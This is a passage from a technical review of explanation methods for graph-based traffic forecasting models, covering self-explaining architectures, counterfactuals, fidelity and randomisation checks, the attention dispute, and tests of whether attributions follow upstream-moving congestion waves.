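According to *ST-TGExplainer* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), explanation methods applied after training are often slow and sensitive to small changes in the model or the graph. The alternative is to build the explanation into the model, which first selects part of its input and then predicts from that part.

Tang, Xia and Huang (2023), in *Explainable Spatio-Temporal Graph Neural Networks*, did this for traffic with a model called STExplainer. It has one graph that links detectors and another that links the time steps of the input window. A small network computes a probability $p$ of keeping each link, the model draws a random subset accordingly, and information passes only along the links in that subset. To prevent the model from keeping everything, training adds a penalty for each link,

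$$p\log\frac{p}{r} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-r},$$

which pulls $p$ towards a preset value $r$. In the schedules they tried, $r$ starts at 0.9 and falls as training proceeds. The mean absolute error on PEMS04 was 18.57, compared with 19.21 for the best competing model, so selecting inputs need not make forecasts worse.

The subgraph does not contain everything the forecast depends on. STExplainer's last layer also receives the detector's identity, the time of day, the day of the week and the recent readings, none of which pass through the selected links. A forecast that depended mostly on the time of day could therefore still have a plausible subgraph.

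*GINTRIP* (Royat, Moghadas and colleagues, 2024) selects detectors instead of links. It computes a probability of including each detector and replaces the state of every unselected one with random noise with a matching mean and variance. It also compares the selection with prototypes, learned patterns typical of congested or uncongested traffic. One term in the training loss rewards selections whose detectors are connected in the graph. A selected run of neighbouring detectors is therefore partly a product of that term, and only weak evidence that the model has learned how congestion spreads.

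Two further models make their selection once, during training. *Self Explainable Graph Convolutional Recurrent Network for Spatio-Temporal Forecasting* (García-Sigüenza, Curado and colleagues, 2025) introduced SEGCRN, which discards links it doesn't need. *PruneGCRN* (García-Sigüenza, Nanni and colleagues, 2025) introduced a model that discards whole detectors and replaces each one's readings with a learned constant. Its training loss multiplies the forecast error by a factor that grows with the number of detectors still in use. Training produces one list of detectors for the whole dataset. García-Sigüenza, Nanni and colleagues offer this list as an explanation of the forecasting problem, not of the model's behaviour, and it can't show why the forecast for 8:15 today is low.

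### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation could raise the example's forecast from 66 to 80 by changing the downstream speed from 30 to 65, or the detector's own speed from 90 to 113. If the free speed is 100, only the first change is realistic. Many different changes can usually produce the target forecast, so a method needs rules for choosing among them.

Wang, Xin and colleagues set out such rules in *Counterfactual explanations for deep learning-based traffic forecasting*. Their model forecast speeds on 3,169 road segments in Thousand Oaks, California, from past speeds, weather, the time, and three fixed features of each segment: the speed limit, the number of lanes, and the number of nearby amenities such as restaurants and car parks. For a changed input $x'$, they minimise four objectives together:

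- **Validity**, $|f(x') - y_{\text{target}}|$, is the distance between the new forecast and the desired one.
- **Proximity**, $\lVert x - x' \rVert_1$, is the total size of the changes.
- **Sparsity**, $\lVert x - x' \rVert_0$, is the number of features that change.
- **Plausibility** is the average distance from $x'$ to its three nearest neighbours in the observed data.

An evolutionary algorithm produces a set of trade-offs between the four objectives, and the user picks one by weighting the objectives. Users can also limit the range of a feature or forbid changes to it. A directional constraint penalises changes in the wrong direction, such as a reduction in amenities, and a weighting constraint increases the penalty for changing a chosen feature.

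In the main test, the model forecast an average speed of 30.10 km/h for a suburban segment between 9:00 and 10:00, and the target was 56 km/h. The chosen counterfactual changed 32 features and raised the forecast to 54.65 km/h. It raised the speed limit along the road from 72 to 105.62 km/h, generally increased the number of amenities and made small changes to the lanes. The same procedure hardly changed the forecast for a highway segment.

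This explanation is faithful in a narrow sense, because the model does output 54.65 for the changed input, but it is not a good reason to build restaurants. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model associates amenities with quiet residential roads, so adding them makes the input for a busy road resemble that of a quiet one. The data cover a single month and treat amenities, lanes and speed limits as fixed, so the model could learn about these features only by comparing different roads, not from one road before and after a change. The counterfactual also leaves the slow speeds recorded between 8:00 and 8:55 unchanged, although a road with a different layout would have had different traffic in that hour too.

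The accuracy figures are another reason for caution. Adding all the contextual features, including weather and time, reduced the model's mean error by only about 0.4 km/h, yet changing three of them moved this forecast by almost 25 km/h. Changing recent readings would be more useful for an audit of congestion than changing fixed features, but Wang and colleagues leave that to future work.

### What each method gives an auditor

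| Method | Output for a traffic graph | Does it show delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, Integrated Gradients | A signed share of the forecast for each reading of each detector | Yes, unless the software groups the readings |
| GNNExplainer, PGExplainer | A strength between 0 and 1 for each link | No, if the links join only detectors |
| Attention weights | A weight for each pair of detectors or time steps, in each layer | In part |
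| STExplainer | Links between detectors and, separately, links between time steps | In part |
| GINTRIP | The detectors selected for one input window | No |
| SEGCRN, PruneGCRN | The links or detectors left after training | No |
| Counterfactuals | A changed input and its forecast | Only if the changes are to past readings |

Shapley values and Integrated Gradients are the natural choice for testing delays, because they can assign credit to one detector at one past time. The other methods can still be used to test direction, or whether the model uses detectors that are much too far away.

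### Scoring an explanation by removing and keeping inputs

The usual test of faithfulness is to change the input and run the model again. Fidelity by removal is the average change in the forecast when one removes the inputs that the explanation names and leaves the rest:

$$F_{\text{remove}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |f(x_i) - f(x_i \text{ without the explanation})|.$$

Fidelity by keeping does the opposite, removing everything except the named inputs:

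$$F_{\text{keep}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |f(x_i) - f(\text{the explanation alone})|.$$

A good explanation has a high removal score and a low keeping score, which some papers call infidelity. Sparsity is $1 - m/M$, where the explanation names $m$ of the $M$ inputs. It should be reported with the other two scores because an explanation that names every input gets a perfect keeping score without showing which inputs matter.

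Suppose the explanation in the example names only the downstream reading, and we replace any removed reading with 100. Removing the downstream reading gives 54 + 40 = 94, which changes the forecast by 28. Keeping only that reading gives 60 + 12 = 72, which changes it by 6. Sparsity is 0.5. If the explanation had named the detector's own reading instead, these changes would have been 6 and 28, so the test correctly ranks the downstream reading higher as the reason for the slowdown.

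When the replacement value is 0, removing the selected inputs changes the forecast by 12 and keeping only those inputs changes it by 54, so the same explanation now looks bad. An auditor who computed attributions with free flow as the baseline but scored them by inserting zeros could reject a correct explanation.

On PEMS04, Tang and colleagues found that STExplainer had better fidelity and sparsity than GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and another mask method, GraphMask. Royat and colleagues report higher fidelity by removal for GINTRIP than for STExplainer. This second comparison is hard to interpret because the score is the change in the forecast when inputs are removed, and the two forecasts come from different models. A model that reacts strongly to any removal will score well even with a poor explanation. Comparing the effect of removing the named inputs with that of removing random sets of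 the same size, on the same model, would correct for this.

Tang and colleagues used these scores because traffic datasets have no known correct explanations. They also present a case in which STExplainer strongly linked two detectors whose readings rose and fell together. This shows that the detectors are correlated, but readings from two freeways on opposite sides of a city would also rise and fall together if both freeways filled at eight.

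### How the scores fail

**Unrealistic inputs.** Setting one detector to 100 when its neighbours in a queue read 30 produces a pattern that hardly ever occurs on a road. The model was not trained to handle such a pattern, so the forecast may change because the input is strange and not because the reading mattered. GINTRIP's random noise has a realistic average and spread, but the readings of neighbouring detectors still do not fit together. Replacing the readings for a whole stretch of road with those from another day is safer, though they will still not match the surrounding readings at the edges of the stretch.

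**Redundant sensors.** If two detectors stand close together in the same queue, the model may need only one of them. If the downstream speed in the example were instead the lower of two downstream readings, both 30, setting either one to 100 would change nothing, because the other would still be 30. Setting both to 100 would move the forecast by 28. Removing one reading at a time would therefore show no effect for either, while Shapley values with a free-flow reference would give each −14.

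This kind of redundancy is common in traffic data. García-Sigüenza and colleagues trained PruneGCRN ten times on PEMS-BAY, keeping 19 of the 325 detectors each time. Only one detector was in all ten selections, and 14 were in at least half. A list of important detectors from one training run therefore depends partly on chance.

*GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) shows that a self-explaining model can give an explanation that hides how it reached its answer, even though it predicts from the same inputs that it shows. In the paper's simplest example, a model must decide whether a graph has more blue nodes than red. Every graph also contains one green and one violet node, which are irrelevant to the answer. The part of the model that selects the explanation can compare the numbers of blue and red nodes itself, then select the violet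 node if there are more blue nodes and the green node otherwise. The part that makes the prediction then needs only the colour of that node. The model is always right, but its explanation leaves out the red and blue nodes that determined the answer.

Azzolin and colleagues proved that five published designs can reach the lowest possible error this way. They then trained three designs to do so on four datasets, and the models learned to show the chosen irrelevant nodes with little or no loss of accuracy. The usual scores often failed to flag these explanations. Depending on the model and dataset, a keeping test rejected between 8% and 93% of them, and a removal test between 4% and 58%. A keeping test can fail in the colour example because, with only the green node left, red and blue are tied at zero, so the model selects green again and its prediction stays the same.

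It can also happen without deliberate training. One model trained in the ordinary way to recognise handwritten digits was about 87% accurate while highlighting background pixels.

These experiments tested graph classification, not traffic forecasting, so they don't show that STExplainer or GINTRIP behaves like this. But Tang and colleagues adapted STExplainer's selection step from GSAT, one of the designs that Azzolin and colleagues manipulated. A road network also has enough detectors for a hidden code. By selecting one of 207 detectors, a model could signal any whole-number speed from 0 to 206 km/h.

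Azzolin and colleagues propose a stricter test. It keeps the stated explanation, adds back many different portions of the remaining input, and records the largest change in the prediction. If the explanation is sufficient, none of these additions should change the prediction. With 50 trials per graph, the test rejected 48% to 100% of the planted explanations. However, it can reject a faithful explanation when one of the trial inputs is unrealistic, and it does not detect irrelevant inputs included alongside those the model uses.

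### Randomisation and retraining

A randomisation check replaces the model's trained weights with random ones and recomputes the explanation. If the explanation hardly changes, it depends little on what the model learned. Sarpong and Commey list failures of such checks among the common faults of attribution methods.

With traffic data, explanations can look alike before and after randomising the model's weights, even when the explanation method is sound. With random weights of 0.5 and 0.5, the example's attributions against free flow would be −5 and −35, in the same order as the original −6 and −28, because the slow reading is much further from free flow than the other reading. A graph network also passes information only along its links, whatever its weights, so nearby detectors tend to rank highest both before and after randomisation. Comparing the accumulated gradients, without multiplying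 them by the distance from the reference, removes the first of these effects.

The randomised model is useful for the later comparison with physics. If its attributions match the direction and distance of congestion waves as closely as the trained model's do, the match comes from the graph and the readings and is not evidence of learning.

A variant of the check retrains the model on wrong targets, such as speeds recorded at the same hour on a randomly chosen day. Today's readings then carry little information about the target beyond the time of day, so their attributions should shrink.

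Removal with retraining deals with the problem of unrealistic inputs. The auditor removes the top-ranked inputs from both the training and test data, trains a new model, and checks whether its error rises more than it does after removing random inputs. Because the new model is trained without the removed readings, test inputs that lack them resemble its training data.

The drawback is that this tests a different model. If the original model relied on one of two neighbouring detectors, the new model can use the other with no loss of accuracy, and a correct explanation of the original would seem to fail. The test measures how much forecasting depends on an input, not how much the original model used it.

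García-Sigüenza and colleagues ran a similar comparison, but chose which detectors to keep instead of which to remove, and trained a model for each choice. On PEMS-BAY, the mean absolute error was 1.66 mph with all detectors. With 95% of them removed, it was 2.46 mph for the set PruneGCRN learned, 2.71 mph for random sets, and 3.69 mph for detectors chosen for their low correlation with the rest. With half removed, the learned and random sets were even closer, at 2.00 and 2.06 mph. When random detectors do this well, a retraining test has little power to distinguish a good ranking from a mediocre one.

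### The dispute over attention

Researchers, mainly those who work on language, have disputed since 2019 whether attention weights explain a prediction. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace reported that the weights often correlated poorly with gradient measures of importance, and that very different weights could give the same prediction. For example, if a layer in a traffic model averages the speeds at detectors D and E, and both read 60, the weights 0.9 and 0.1 give the same result as 0.1 and 0.9. An auditor who read the weights as importance would credit the same forecast mainly to D in the first case and mainly to E in the second.

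Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation*, also from 2019, that attention weights can't be separated from the model that learned them. The swapped weights work when D and E agree, but a model also has to forecast well when D reads 60 and E reads 20. They argued that a fair test should train a whole alternative model, and that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on what one expects from an explanation. Several explanations can be acceptable at once if any account that fits the prediction will do, but alternatives are a serious objection if the aim is to find the one set of inputs that the model used.

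An auditor of traffic predictors has that second aim, so the critics' argument matters more here. García-Sigüenza and colleagues take a middle position, regarding attention weights as a useful clue to how information flows inside a model, good for debugging and forming hypotheses, but pointing out that nothing in training makes the weights explanatory. *Explaining spatial information flow in short-term traffic forecasting models*, a 2026 study of a gated attention network, reports that researchers had not yet established whether such internal measures can be trusted in traffic models. The practical approach is to treat attention weights as one more candidate explanation and test them by closing the links with the largest weights and checking whether the forecast changes.

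### Checks to pass before any comparison with physics

An explanation should pass the following checks on the model under audit. The auditor should run them separately for free-flowing and congested periods.

1. **Reference and arithmetic.** State the reference input, and whether zero means a standing jam, a missing reading or an average. For Shapley values and Integrated Gradients, confirm that the attributions add up to the forecast minus the forecast at the reference, which in the free-flow example is −34. Then repeat the calculation with a second reference that asks the same question, such as real readings from a clear day, and drop any finding that changes.
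2. **Removal and keeping.** Use replacement values that match the reference. The named inputs should do clearly better than random sets of the same size, and better than simply naming the nearest detectors.
3. **Groups.** Remove neighbouring detectors together as well as singly, so that a redundant pair does not pass for two irrelevant sensors.
4. **Random weights.** The explanation should change substantially when the model's weights are random.
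5. **Inputs outside the explanation.** For a self-explaining model, hold the selected inputs fixed and vary the others, using realistic readings. If the forecast moves a lot, the model is using something that it does not show.

Retraining is a useful additional check, but it should not be part of the minimum set because a correct explanation can fail it. A method that fails the checks in congestion is not ready to be tested against congestion waves, even if it passes in free flow and its average over the day is good.

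## Testing the direction and delay of congestion

An explanation that has passed those checks shows which readings the model uses. An auditor can then test whether the influence of those readings travels as congestion does, upstream at 10 to 20 km/h. The test requires an attribution for every reading from every sensor, the road distances between sensors, and a few dozen separate jams on a road with sensors upstream and downstream of the one being forecast.

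### The procedure

1. **Choose episodes by measured speed.** On a freeway with a free speed of 100 km/h, a congested episode might be half an hour in which the forecast sensor and its neighbours all stay below 70 km/h, and a free-flow episode one in which they all stay above 90. Leave out the moments when a queue arrives, because its tail moves at a different speed from the waves inside it. Count each jam once, since consecutive forecasts share almost all their readings.
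2. **Compute the attributions.** Use readings from a clear road as the reference for congested episodes. Free-flow episodes need a different reference, such as readings from a jam, or their attributions will all be close to zero.
3. **Sort them by distance and delay.** Give each sensor a distance $d$ from the forecast sensor, positive if it is downstream. Then average the absolute attributions $|\phi|$ over the episodes for each distance and delay $\tau$.
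4. **Compute the downstream share**, leaving out the forecast sensor's own readings:

$$D = \frac{\sum_{d_j > 0}\sum_{\tau} |\phi_{j,\tau}|}{\sum_{d_j \neq 0}\sum_{\tau} |\phi_{j,\tau}|}.$$

5. **Fit a wave speed.** Find the delay at which each downstream sensor's attribution peaks, and fit a line to delay against distance.
6. **Shuffle the sensor positions** and repeat steps 4 and 5, to see what chance would produce.

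$D$ should be well above its shuffled value in congestion and lower in free flow. If the model's only inputs are speeds, $D$ may fall no further than an even split there, because free-flow waves barely show up in speed readings.

### The best sensor depends on the horizon

For a forecast 15 minutes ahead, the congestion wave that matters is the one now 5 km downstream, if waves travel at 20 km/h. A slowdown that is now only 2 km downstream will have passed the forecast sensor by then and be 3 km upstream. For any wave speed $w$ and horizon $h$, the newest reading is most informative at a distance of

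$$d = wh,$$

so the distance grows from 1.7 km at 5 minutes to 10 km at 30. Older readings are most informative farther away still, at $d = w\tau$.

An auditor who looked only at the next sensor along the road could therefore wrongly conclude that the model had missed the wave. Nearer sensors will usually receive some attribution too, because a jam 2 km away makes it more likely that traffic will still be slow in 15 minutes. But their attributions will tend to peak at the newest reading, whatever the wave speed.

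Attribution peaks at the newest reading distort the fit. Suppose the wave speed is 20 km/h, the horizon is 15 minutes, and there are sensors 2, 4 and 6 km downstream. The true delays are 6, 12 and 18 minutes, but with five-minute readings the attributions would peak at 15, 15 and 20 minutes. A line fitted through the origin would then give a wave speed of 16 km/h. Sensors whose attributions peak at the newest reading should be left out of the fit, or at least be shown to make little difference to it.

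### A worked case

Take a model that forecasts five minutes ahead. In congestion, its attributions peak at delays of 5, 10 and 20 minutes for sensors 2, 4 and 6 km downstream. If a wave takes the same time over every kilometre, delay is proportional to distance, and the least-squares slope of a line through the origin is

$$b = \frac{\sum d\tau}{\sum d^2} = \frac{2 \times 5 + 4 \times 10 + 6 \times 20}{2^2 + 4^2 + 6^2} = \frac{170}{56} = 3.04 \text{ minutes per km},$$

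or about 19.8 km/h. The nearest sensor peaks at the newest reading, so its true delay could be shorter, but without it the fit still gives 19.5 km/h.

This agrees with the measured speeds, but the estimate is rough. Because the readings are five minutes apart, the time of each peak could be off by up to 2.5 minutes. If all three were off by that much in the same direction, the estimate would be 16.8 or 24.0 km/h. Fitting a line that doesn't have to pass through the origin gives 16.0 km/h, but it also gives an impossible delay of −3.3 minutes at zero distance.

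### What shuffling shows

To shuffle, the auditor keeps the attributions but assigns them to the sensor positions at random. With three sensors there are only six possible arrangements:

| Delays at 2, 4 and 6 km (minutes) | Fitted speed (km/h) | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 10, 20 (actual) | 19.8 | 8.9 |
| 10, 5, 20 | 21.0 | 67.9 |
| 5, 20, 10 | 22.4 | 123.2 |
| 10, 20, 5 | 25.8 | 223.2 |
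| 20, 5, 10 | 28.0 | 267.9 |
| 20, 10, 5 | 30.5 | 308.9 |

Half of these arrangements give a speed between 19 and 23 km/h. Even the last one, in which the farthest sensor has the shortest delay, gives 30.5 km/h. A believable speed is therefore very weak evidence, and the auditor should compare the errors instead. The actual arrangement has the smallest error, but that would happen by chance one time in six. Six sensors would allow 720 arrangements, enough for a meaningful test.

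The downstream share needs the same comparison, because sensors are rarely spaced evenly. With eight sensors downstream and three upstream, equal credit for every sensor would give a downstream share of 73%.

Shuffling does not rule out a pattern that comes from the model's design. Some recurrent graph networks pass information across only one or two links per time step, so only a distant sensor's older readings can affect the forecast. Even before training, such a model would show delays that grow with distance, both upstream and downstream of the forecast sensor. The auditor should therefore fit the upstream sensors too, and repeat the whole test on a copy of the model with random weights.

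### A study that measured direction

Li, Knoop and van Lint (2021), in *Multistep traffic forecasting by dynamic graph convolution*, came closest to this test. They trained a model on speeds from the Rotterdam ring road, divided into 200-metre links, and from freeways around Amsterdam, divided into 400-metre links. The data came from weekday afternoons in 27 congested weeks of 2018. At each time step, the model computes new weights for each link, covering all links up to $k$ links away in either direction. The weights add up to one, and the model bases its forecast on the weighted average of the current speeds.

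They reduced the weights for link $i$ to one number, the attention coefficient:

$$f_i = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{m=-k}^{k} m\,W_{i,i+m},$$

where $W_{i,i+m}$ is the weight on the link $m$ places downstream. The coefficient is 1 if all the weight is on the farthest downstream link and −1 if it is all on the farthest upstream link.

As the forecast speed fell below 70 km/h, the average coefficient rose on all five datasets, and the weight moved to links farther downstream. In free flow, the model spread its weight about evenly around the link being forecast. The design allowed the model to treat upstream and downstream links differently but did not specify which to favor, so the model learned this from the data.

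This is good evidence of direction, with some reservations. Li, Knoop and van Lint grouped the results by forecast speed, which depends on the weights. A model that put more weight on any slow link would forecast a lower speed, so the grouping could exaggerate the trend. The grouping would not explain why the weight moved downstream rather than upstream. They also did not compare the results with shuffled positions. The model computes its weights from a memory of earlier traffic on other links, so the coefficient leaves out part of what affected the forecast.

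They tested delay by retraining the model with different values of $k$ and with time steps of one to five minutes. The distance with the lowest error grew in proportion to the time step, at 19.8 km/h. This speed matches the worked case only by coincidence. The standard error was 1.66 km/h, which with only five points gives a 95% interval of roughly 14.5 to 25.1 km/h.

The distance a model can reach in each step affects how well it forecasts congestion waves. With two-minute steps and a reach of two links, information could travel only 400 metres per step, or 12 km/h. That model forecast waves moving at about 13 km/h, when the real ones moved at about 18 km/h. With a reach of four links, the forecasts had clear wave boundaries in the right places, but with eight they blurred, apparently because several waves were within reach at once.

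These results show how far a model's inputs need to reach for it to forecast well, but not the delays at which any one trained model's attributions peak, so step 5 of the procedure would still be worth doing. Li, Knoop and van Lint also warn that their model is not suitable for predicting when congestion will begin, as their evidence is about how existing jams spread.

Averages can also hide exceptions that make physical sense. At some ramps, the coefficient stayed near zero even at very low speeds, and these were places where jams regularly stopped spreading. An auditor who required every congested sensor to depend on downstream readings would wrongly count these ramps as failures.

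### Studies that displayed influences without measuring direction

*An Explainer for Temporal Graph Neural Networks* (He, Vu and colleagues, 2022) begins with the right prediction, that upstream roads affect downstream roads in free flow and downstream roads affect upstream roads in congestion. The method disturbs the readings of randomly chosen roads, records which forecasts change, and fits a network of dependencies to the results. It then searches for periods of the day in which a single network fits well.

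They applied the method to a model of taxi speeds on 156 roads in Shenzhen. For one road, it identified three neighbours as influential early in the morning, and almost every road within two links in the evening. They suggested the evening was probably busier. For another road, they guessed the rush hour from the number of dependencies between 8:00 and 10:00. They didn't count how many of the influential roads were upstream or downstream, so they didn't test their own prediction. The method could not have tested delay either, because it disturbs only the newest reading and holds the model's memory of earlier readings fixed.

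In *ST-GRAT*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2020) looked at attention weights in a model trained on METR-LA. During an evening jam at sensor 115, the model paid more attention to sensor 145, which is 0.9 miles away and whose speed changed about 30 minutes earlier. They presented this as a sign that the model had learned how roads depend on one another. But the implied speed is only 2.9 km/h, far too slow for a wave inside a jam. The tail of a queue can move that slowly, and two places that simply fill up at different times can produce the same delay. They did not say which sensor was downstream.

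They did test distance. For 144 sensors, they compared the farthest sensor that received attention at 6:00, when traffic was light, with the farthest at 18:00, when it was heavy. The average distance was 414.3 miles in light traffic and 326.4 in heavy traffic, a statistically significant difference. The unit must be wrong, since all the sensors are in one county. The shorter distance in heavy traffic fits the theory, because waves cover less distance in congestion over the same horizon. However, the data come from a single day, and the result would look the same whether the nearer sensors were upstream or downstream.

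ST-GRAT is also an awkward model for measuring the share of attention on downstream sensors. Half of its attention heads (parallel sets of weights) can use only upstream sensors, which traffic comes from, and the other half can use only downstream sensors, which traffic goes to. Each head divides a fixed total of attention between those sensors and the forecast sensor's existing information, so attention can't move directly from upstream to downstream sensors when a jam forms.

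Jin, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *A Visual Analytics System for Improving Attention-based Traffic Forecasting Models*, built a tool called AttnAnalyzer that compares ST-GRAT's attention with timing in the data. It uses two methods:

- **Dynamic time warping** measures how similar two speed records are after stretching or compressing time to line them up, here by up to 20 minutes. It finds roads with similar patterns but discards the delay between them.
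- **A Granger test** asks whether one road's past speeds improve predictions of another's, beyond what the second road's own past provides. A larger $F$ value means a larger improvement.

In Ulsan, South Korea, road 112 helped to predict its neighbour, road 113 ($F = 16.2$), but when speeds changed suddenly the model attended to three more distant roads. In Los Angeles, road 206 helped to predict road 38 ($F = 5.9$), but the model hardly attended to road 206. This test does compare an explanation with the data, and the model's attention matched the data poorly.

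AttnAnalyzer does not check whether the leading road is downstream or how fast the influence would have to travel, so it still does not test direction. Two roads can also pass a Granger test because a common cause affects traffic on both. At the tool's 5% threshold, about 10 of the other 206 sensors in Los Angeles would pass by chance.

Jin and colleagues then tried to correct the model. For the tenth of roads with the largest errors, they replaced the attention weights with those of better-forecast roads. When they chose the better-forecast roads by time warping alone, the average error fell from 8.98 to 8.39 in Ulsan and from 7.68 to 7.55 in Los Angeles. Adding the Granger test reduced it slightly further, to 8.37 and 7.48. Most of the benefit therefore came from choosing roads with similar patterns, and little from knowing which road changed first.

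### A delay that fits the wrong direction

In *Short-Term Traffic Congestion Prediction Using Machine Learning*, Theodoropoulos, Nikolarakis and Theodoridis (2026) trained XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, to predict whether traffic at a sensor would be congested 10 to 60 minutes later. They used PEMS-BAY and one-minute data from two freeways in Rotterdam. On both datasets, XGBoost was more accurate than the two neural networks they compared it with.

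In the Dutch data, sensors near a tunnel and an interchange were among the most important inputs for three of the four places being forecast. Theodoropoulos and colleagues report that congestion at these "upstream locations" came 15 to 25 minutes before congestion downstream. They say this delay closely matches wave speeds on Dutch freeways and confirms that the model learned physically meaningful relationships.

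But congestion waves travel upstream, so a jam at an upstream sensor can't reach a downstream one in this way. Dense traffic that is still moving freely does travel downstream and could explain the link, but at 100 km/h it would cover 25 to 42 km in 15 to 25 minutes. A congestion wave at 20 km/h would cover 5 to 8 km upstream in the same time. Theodoropoulos and colleagues give no distances, so the delay can't be converted into a speed. They may have used "upstream" loosely to mean the place where congestion starts, in which case the link could be sound.

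They also take it as a good sign that the same sensors were important at horizons of 10, 20 and 30 minutes. For a congestion wave, this is only partly a good sign. If the wave takes 15 to 25 minutes to travel from a sensor to the forecast location, a model forecasting 10 minutes ahead can use an older reading from that sensor. At 30 minutes, the wave that will arrive at the forecast time has not reached the sensor yet. A sensor that stays important at that horizon may be important because its readings reflect generally heavy traffic that afternoon.

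### When smoothing puts the wave into the data

The Shapley study of Interstate 24 by Mo and colleagues looks well suited to a direction test. They looked for the precursors of a traffic breakdown in the area downstream of it, and they had data on flow and density as well as speed. Their model divides four lanes into 684 cells and uses 10-second steps. However, they present the results only as maps of Shapley values around two cells and do not report a downstream share, a delay or a fitted speed.

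Computing these numbers from their data would not settle the matter, because the inputs are not raw measurements. The radar detectors report every 30 seconds, so at most one time step in three can contain a new measurement. Mo and colleagues used the adaptive smoothing method to fill in the other time steps and the cells between detectors. Treiber and Helbing (2002) designed this filter in *An adaptive smoothing method for traffic state identification from incomplete information*, assuming that disturbances travel upstream at a constant speed in congestion and downstream in free flow. Mo and colleagues cite the later version by Treiber and colleagues, which was tested on the M42 with an upstream speed of 15 km/h.

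Suppose a detector records a sudden slowdown in a jam. With an assumed wave speed of 15 km/h, the filter puts much the same slowdown into a cell half a kilometre upstream two minutes later, whether or not anyone measured it there. A model trained on these cells can learn the filter's rule. Faithful attributions would then point downstream with the right delay and pass the test, even if the model had learned nothing from real waves. If the filter also averages over later readings, as offline smoothing usually does, the inputs may contain information from after the time of the forecast.

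Smoothed data is still useful, because the filter's assumption is broadly correct and real detectors still determine when each jam begins. But the auditor should restrict the fit to cells that contain detectors, and preferably retrain the model on unsmoothed readings. The auditor can also smooth the data again with assumed speeds of 10 and 30 km/h, retrain, and repeat the fit. If the fitted speed follows the assumed speed, the result describes the filter. Interstate 24 also has an independent benchmark, since Ji and colleagues used vehicle trajectories to measure waves there at about 18 to 20 km/h. A fitted speed of 15 km/h would suggest that the model had learned the filter's setting.

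Li, Knoop and van Lint also used adaptive smoothing to fill in missing points. The smoothing could account for part of their result, depending on how many points were missing. Repeating their analysis on periods with complete data would show how large that part is.

### Direction in the model's design

Some models have the expected direction built in. *Learning Traffic Speed Dynamics from Visualizations* (2021) describes a neural network that estimates speeds between measurements. The network's filters cover only places and times from which a change could have arrived, given a maximum vehicle speed and an upstream wave speed. An explanation of this network would respect those limits even if it were poorly trained, so passing the test would be no evidence of learning.

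Other designs make direction hard to learn. Mo and colleagues used an undirected graph, which treats the link between two cells the same both ways. On a uniform stretch of road, their graph filter gives equal weight to cells at equal distances upstream and downstream. Unless another part of the model distinguishes individual cells, a slowdown half a mile ahead would affect the forecast in the same way as an identical one half a mile behind. The Shapley values for the two sides could then differ only if the readings or the road layout differed.

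Alisetti, Kalagi and Krishnagopal (2025), in *Beyond Attention*, go further and make the learned links themselves symmetric. Their model, InterGAT, learns a score for every pair of sensors in a matrix $I$, then averages the matrix with its mirror image:

$$I \leftarrow \tfrac{1}{2}(I + I^{\mathsf{T}}).$$

The model now applies what it learned about B's influence on A equally to A's influence on B. The stated justification is that relationships are symmetric in many spatial settings. But influence in a traffic jam is asymmetric, because a driver reacts far more to the vehicle in front than to the one behind.

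The model then rescales each row so that the weights for each sensor add up to one. This makes the matrix slightly asymmetric, but the asymmetry comes from differences in the number of neighbours, not from a direction of influence. Take sensors A, B and C in order along a road, with scores of 1 for neighbours and for each sensor with itself, and 0 between A and C. The final step of the rescaling exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the row's total. Using that step alone, B gets a weight of 0.42 in both A's row and C's row, while A and C each get 0.33 in B's row. B's weight is larger in both directions along the road because A and C each have only one neighbour, while B has two.

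A symmetric matrix could still favour downstream sensors along a single road if the scores kept rising from one pair of sensors to the next. But InterGAT uses the same matrix at every time step, so this preference could not reverse when congestion began. The matrix also cannot show a delay, because it has no entries for different times.

The model still forecast well. On a week of Los Angeles data, its mean absolute error an hour ahead was 4.82, compared with 7.35 for a similar model with ordinary attention. Alisetti and colleagues also found that in one of the matrix's four attention heads, weights between sensors in the same cluster of the road network were on average about four times those between clusters. This shows that the head gives more weight to closely connected sensors, but it doesn't show that the head has learned which way congestion moves. To test direction in such a model,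 an auditor would have to compute attributions for the whole network, including the recurrent part that processes the readings in order, instead of relying on the matrix.

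## Testing explanations against measured flow and the rush hour

InterGAT's matrix is the same at every hour, so nobody can compare it with the way traffic changes over a day. Li, Chen and Jin built a predictor with an internal measure that does change, a number for how much the model draws on neighbouring detectors, produced for every detector at every reading. They compared this number with measured flow, then removed parts of the model and retrained it to see whether the forecasts depended on them. As far as they know, nobody had checked such a measure in both ways before.

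### A gate between each detector and its neighbours

The data cover 2019 in 30-minute intervals and come from 498 loop detectors on England's trunk roads, one for each direction of 249 road segments. The model uses twelve readings, or six hours of traffic, to forecast flow and speed for the next half hour. It is a modified version of ST-MetaNet, a published predictor with an encoder that processes the readings in order and a decoder that produces the forecast. Each has two recurrent layers, with a graph layer between them that combines information across detectors.

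The original model mixed each detector's state with those of its neighbours in a proportion that was the same everywhere and at all times. Li, Chen and Jin replaced this proportion with a gate $\rho$:

$$\bar{h} = (1-\rho)\,h + \rho\,\tilde{h}, \qquad \rho = \sigma\big(g(\tilde{h}, h)\big).$$

Here $h$ is the detector's own state, a list of 32 numbers that summarises its readings so far, and $\tilde{h}$ is the combined state of its neighbours. A small neural network $g$ takes both states, and $\sigma$ maps its output to a gate value between 0 and 1. With a gate of 0.4, the new state is 60% the detector's own and 40% its neighbours'. Attention weights show only how the model divides that 40% among the neighbours.

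### The comparison with flow

Li, Chen and Jin looked at forecasts for four times of day on Monday 4 November and Sunday 10 November. They averaged each detector's encoder gate over the six-hour window and compared it with the flow at the time being forecast. They measured the match by rank correlation, which is 1 if the detectors rank in the same order on both quantities and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

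| Time forecast | Correlation with flow, Monday | Correlation with flow, Sunday | Mean gate, Monday | Mean gate, Sunday | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 03:44 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.3847 | 0.3837 | 0.0010 |
| 09:44 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.3904 | 0.3761 | 0.0143 |
| 15:44 | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.3780 | 0.3777 | 0.0003 |
| 21:44 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.4171 | 0.4059 | 0.0112 |

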